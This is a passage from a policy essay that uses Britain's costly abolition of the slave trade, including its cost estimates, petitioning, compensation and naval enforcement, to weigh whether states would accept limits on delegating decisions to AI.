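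Extra income also matters less to people who already have a lot, but how much this helps depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls. Economists often measure well-being by the logarithm of income. On that scale, losing half one's income hurts equally at every level, so a rich country would find the limit no easier to bear than a poor one. If well-being instead follows −1 / income, the same loss hurts 30 times less at an income of 3,000 than at 100. The truth is probably in between, since working hours have fallen slowly, while in the simplest models they would not fall at all under the logarithmic rule. A richer country would then find it easier to give up half its income, but not by as much as the −1 / income rule implies.

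Greater wealth doesn't make limits easier to bear for a country or firm whose success depends on its position relative to others. If a limit costs one of two equal rival countries a tenth of its income, that country can buy only 90% as many weapons as the other. The same is true if both become ten times richer, although their citizens then live far better. A country that feels safe may accept this. A bank has less choice, because customers who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere will leave, however rich the bank's shareholders are.

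The new wealth may also go to people who don't want the limit. In the example, V rises from 5 to 16 because everyone shares in the growth. Suppose instead that the owners of AI companies get the whole gain of 100, and that they would pay nothing for a limit on their own business. Everyone else still has 100 and would still give up only 5, so the country's income doubles but the amount it would pay for the limit stays the same. The owners would also have more money for lobbying, and Puerta notes that interest groups won exceptions to American child labor laws.

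Some owners may want limits for their own safety, and voters can outnumber the owners who don't. A government could tax half of the gain and pay it out to everyone else. That would raise their income to 150 and V to about 10, just enough to pay for the cheaper of the two limits. But voters who live partly on these payments would share the state's financial stake in AI companies.

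## Britain's abolition of the slave trade as a counterexample

The Slavery Abolition Act became law on 28 August 1833, one day before that year's Factory Act. It applied to people who lived thousands of miles from Britain, could not vote there, and produced a large part of its imports without pay. Critics of limits on delegation to AI argue that they would cost too much and that too few voters would defend them. The campaign against slavery succeeded even though both difficulties were more severe for it than for factory reform.

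### What Britain gave up

Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) puts the value of the British West Indian sugar crop at about 4% of Britain's national income. In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade and closed the colonies to new captives, but people already enslaved there remained enslaved.

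The 1833 act freed children under six at once. According to King's Collections, everyone else could be made to serve an "apprenticeship" of four to six years, working without pay for their former owners for three-quarters of the week. The owners received £20 million, or about £25 for each of some 800,000 enslaved people, who received nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the payment at about 5% of GDP. The government borrowed the money and finished repaying it in 2015.

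Britain also tried to stop other countries' slave ships. It kept a naval squadron off West Africa from 1819 to 1869. Marginal Revolution, summarizing research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, reports that anti-slavery patrols took up more than 14% of the fleet at their peak around 1850. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

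### An estimate of the cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Their figure includes government spending, the trade Britain lost, and the higher prices its consumers paid.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
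| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade and supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |

The items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with supplies to slave traders.

The first two lines are the easiest to check. A payment of 5% of GDP, spread over sixty years, comes to about 0.08% a year, close to the figure in the table. But they make up only about a thirteenth of the total. Most of the rest is business that Britain would supposedly have kept without abolition, and the article does not show how Kaufmann and Pape calculated it. A merchant who stopped supplying slave traders could sell cloth to someone else. If the estimate leaves out such replacement sales, and other business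 replaced half of the lost trade in slaves, West Indian exports and sugar shipping, the cost falls to about 1.1% of national income. That would still be almost five times the share that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

### Was slavery already losing its value?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abandoned slavery once it no longer served British capitalism. On his account, the West Indian colonies had been declining since the American Revolution. Their soil was exhausted, their planters were in debt, and the colonies produced more sugar than they could sell without protection from foreign competitors. If Williams was right, abolition provides little evidence about whether a state will give up something valuable.

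Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977). The title refers to his view that Parliament damaged a thriving part of the economy because the public demanded it. He relied on trade statistics, as Williams had. West Indian trade with Britain grew strongly from the early 1780s to the end of the century. Its share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at about 21% in 1803–07 and began its long decline only well after the ban.

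Later events also support Drescher. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. In The New York Review of Books, the historian David Brion Davis describes David Eltis's finding that slave labor became more valuable in these decades as demand for sugar, coffee and cotton rose sharply. British planters had fertile, uncultivated land in Trinidad and Guiana but could no longer import people to work it. Davis concludes that Drescher undercut a vital part of Williams's argument, but adds that Drescher never explained why so many people at the time believed the colonies were in decline.

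A weaker version of Williams's argument holds up better. Brandon (2017), in *From Williams's Thesis to Williams Thesis*, points out that Williams sometimes claimed only that economic conditions gave abolitionists an opportunity, and that Williams's 1938 dissertation took their ideals more seriously than his book did. The prime minister, Lord Grenville, argued in 1807 that planters were producing too much sugar, which may have persuaded some of the Lords. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds two strategic reasons: victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed the threat of invasion, and Parliament did not want the United States, which was about to ban slave imports, to take the moral credit.

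Britain was also at war with most of the other slave-trading nations and could already seize their ships, so it lost unusually little by leaving a profitable trade in 1807. But after the war ended in 1815, competitors took over the trade and Britain still kept its ban for decades. Williams's argument does not explain this well.

### Petitions and chapels

Although enslaved people could not vote, they could revolt. After an 1831 uprising in Jamaica, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist chapels, which turned much of the British public against the planters.

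British abolitionists relied on petitions. They collected more than 60,000 signatures in 1788, about 390,000 in 1791–92 and 750,000 in 1814. In 1833 they sent Parliament more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. 187,000 women signed one of these petitions.

Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters, did most of the organizing. Their three largest groups made up only about 6% of adults in the mid-1830s. But many Dissenters were townspeople who gained the vote in 1832, and afterwards they were about 21% of the electorate. Their chapels already had members, meeting places and money, which eased the difficulty Olson saw in organizing large groups.

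Kaufmann and Pape argue that Dissenters accepted the high costs of abolition because they saw ending slavery abroad as part of reforming England, and that sympathy for distant strangers would not have led them to do so. Many believed that God would punish England for slavery, and some saw the loss of the American colonies as a first punishment. They also thought the planters belonged to the same corrupt establishment that kept Dissenters out of universities and public offices.

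Most Britons considered slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, yet no significant group campaigned against it before the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian of abolition discusses people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. The Americans who told pollsters in 2026 that they wanted limits on AI may be in a similar position. But Britain changed quickly once a campaign existed. Only nine years passed between the first Quaker petition to Parliament and the petitions with 390,000 signatures.

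### The bargain in Parliament

The House of Commons of the 1790s had about thirty committed abolitionists, whom opponents mocked as the "Saints." The planters and their allies had about as many seats, and most members were not firmly committed to either side. Kaufmann and Pape call what followed a "saintly logroll," in which a ruling party took up the Saints' cause when it needed the popularity. In ordinary logrolling, two groups vote for each other's projects, but the Saints had nothing to trade because they disagreed among themselves about everything except slavery.

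In 1807, abolition let an aristocratic government respond to public opinion without giving more people the vote. By 1832 abolitionists could threaten candidates directly. They published lists of candidates who had pledged to support emancipation, and between 140 and 200 of them won seats. From 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were 4 to 16 percentage points apart in national elections, so either could lose power if Dissenters changed sides. The American elections of November 2026 showed that no comparable group yet votes based on AI issues.

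The other half of the bargain was £20 million in compensation for the slave owners. Most abolitionists opposed it because they denied that anyone could own a person, but a Parliament of propertied men would not abolish a form of property without paying for it.

Apprenticeship also preserved much of the old system under a new name. Masters treated their apprentices no better than before, and campaigners complained that the country had paid for emancipation without getting it. After another wave of petitions, the government ended apprenticeship in August 1838. Apprentices had a new legal status but their masters kept the power, much as a loan officer who signs whatever the software recommends makes the decision only on paper. But apprentices knew they were still being coerced, whereas a borrower usually cannot tell whether the officer read the file.

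The alliance had limits. Britain charged higher duties on foreign sugar, much of it slave-grown, than on sugar from its own colonies. From 1835 to 1846 this cost consumers at least £5 million a year, in total nearly three times the compensation payment. Not all of this was a cost of abolition, since Parliament had already favored colonial sugar before emancipation. In 1841 a government fell after it tried to equalize the duties. Parliament equalized them in 1846, which made sugar cheaper for British households and so increased demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil.

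### Imposing the rule at sea

The 1807 ban applied only to British subjects. Parliament made slave trading punishable by fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony in 1811 and treated it as piracy from 1824. But a foreign captain could still carry captives legally, and a British merchant could trade under a foreign flag. In 1817 a British court ruled in the case of a French ship, *Le Louis*, that the navy had no right to search foreign vessels in peacetime without their government's consent.

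Britain therefore had to negotiate treaties one by one. The most useful treaties let each side search the other's ships and seize any clearly equipped for slaving, even if no captives were aboard. This was a proxy rule like the fixed factory day, since shackles or an excessive supply of drinking water could prove the offense. Slavers responded by switching to the flags of countries that had not agreed to such terms, often the United States.

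*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites one historian's estimate that the navy stopped only about 10% of the traffic to Brazil. Suppose a merchant puts 100 into a voyage and loses it all if the navy captures the ship. With a 10% chance of capture, a successful voyage has to bring back only about 111 to break even on average. Rising slave prices could easily cover the extra 11. Traders landed roughly 2.25 million Africans across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1860. Eltis estimates that they would have shipped about 290,000 more without British pressure, which means the pressure reduced the trade by about 11%.

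Britain achieved more by force against weaker governments. In 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships. Brazil passed an effective ban that September, closing the largest remaining market.

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with about 80% of the elimination of the slave trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that such accounts neglect Brazil's role. Brazil's government banned the trade in 1831 without effect, and the later ban worked partly because the state had become stronger and its leaders saw reasons to enforce it. The timing suggests British warships mattered, but the navy could hardly have policed thousands of miles of Brazilian coast without local help.

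Britain was far more cautious with countries that could fight back. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, then backed down. It suspended its search agreement with France in 1845 after French protests. When British ships began stopping suspected slavers off Cuba in 1858, an angry American response made them withdraw.

### Paying for restraint when the gains keep growing

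Limits on delegation would have to bind states that are too powerful to coerce, as the United States and France were in the 1840s and Brazil was not. Neither the United States nor China can send warships into the other's harbors to enforce a rule about software, and no higher authority can make them comply. Britain's sixty-year campaign therefore offers little help with the hardest part of international enforcement, which is binding powerful states.

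Britain also remained the leading industrial and naval power even as its share of world sugar production dropped from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. An economy that grows by 2% a year makes up a loss of 1.8% in about eleven months, if the loss does not keep growing. Planters in Cuba and Brazil could not use their extra sugar to threaten Britain. A country that gains a lead by delegating more decisions to AI might use that lead in weapons or in further AI research, so restraint would be riskier for its rivals than it was for Britain.

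The gain from slavery increased, but human strength limited what each enslaved person could produce. Production in competing slave economies grew by a little over 3% a year in the decades after 1807, mostly because planters used more land and enslaved people. The gain given up by limiting delegation to AI could grow much faster as AI improves.

This also affects whether a government can buy out the losers. If an owner gains g a year from a practice, the interest rate is r, and the gain grows at a rate h below r, the fair lump sum for giving it up is

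g / (r − h)

With a gain of 1 a year and interest of 5%, the government owes 20 if the gain stays constant and 50 if it grows by 3% a year. If the gain grows by 5% or more indefinitely, no finite sum is enough. No gain grows forever, but a legislature would have to guess when the growth would stop, and companies would have an incentive to name a late date. Parliament could also list the people it had to pay in 1833, whereas many firms that would profit from delegating decisions to AI in 2040 do not exist yet.

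The victims of slavery were identifiable people, and campaigners could describe what had happened to them on a particular ship or plantation. A gradual loss of influence over lending or hiring offers few such stories. But supporters of delegation limits can take some encouragement from the Dissenters, who accepted high costs because they believed their own country's future was at stake. People who fear losing control of their own government already have that motive. Churches could again supply organization, as Leo XIV's interest in AI suggests, although they would need members who changed their votes over the issue.

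### What equal rivals did

France and the United States eventually stopped the trade too, but neither did so under an agreement with Britain to give up slavery together. France freed the slaves in its colonies after the revolution of 1848. The United States accepted mutual searches of ships in 1862, after most of the slave states had left the Union. In both cases, political changes at home mattered more than an assurance that rivals would make the same sacrifice.

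Kaufmann and Pape suggest that acting alone may have strengthened Britain's resolve. When governments share the cost of a moral project, each asks whether it is paying more than its share, whereas British politicians could treat the campaign as a matter of national honor. Employers, by contrast, normally accept a labor standard more readily when their competitors have to obey it too.

Britain's abolition of the slave trade shows that states sometimes forgo large gains for a moral purpose, and for people without votes. It is much weaker evidence that equal rivals will forgo such gains together. France left the trade 41 years after Britain's ban, and the United States took 55 years to accept mutual searches of ships. They could wait that long because a late ban was still enforceable. A country that waited as long to limit delegation to AI might no longer have people able to take over the decisions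 again.
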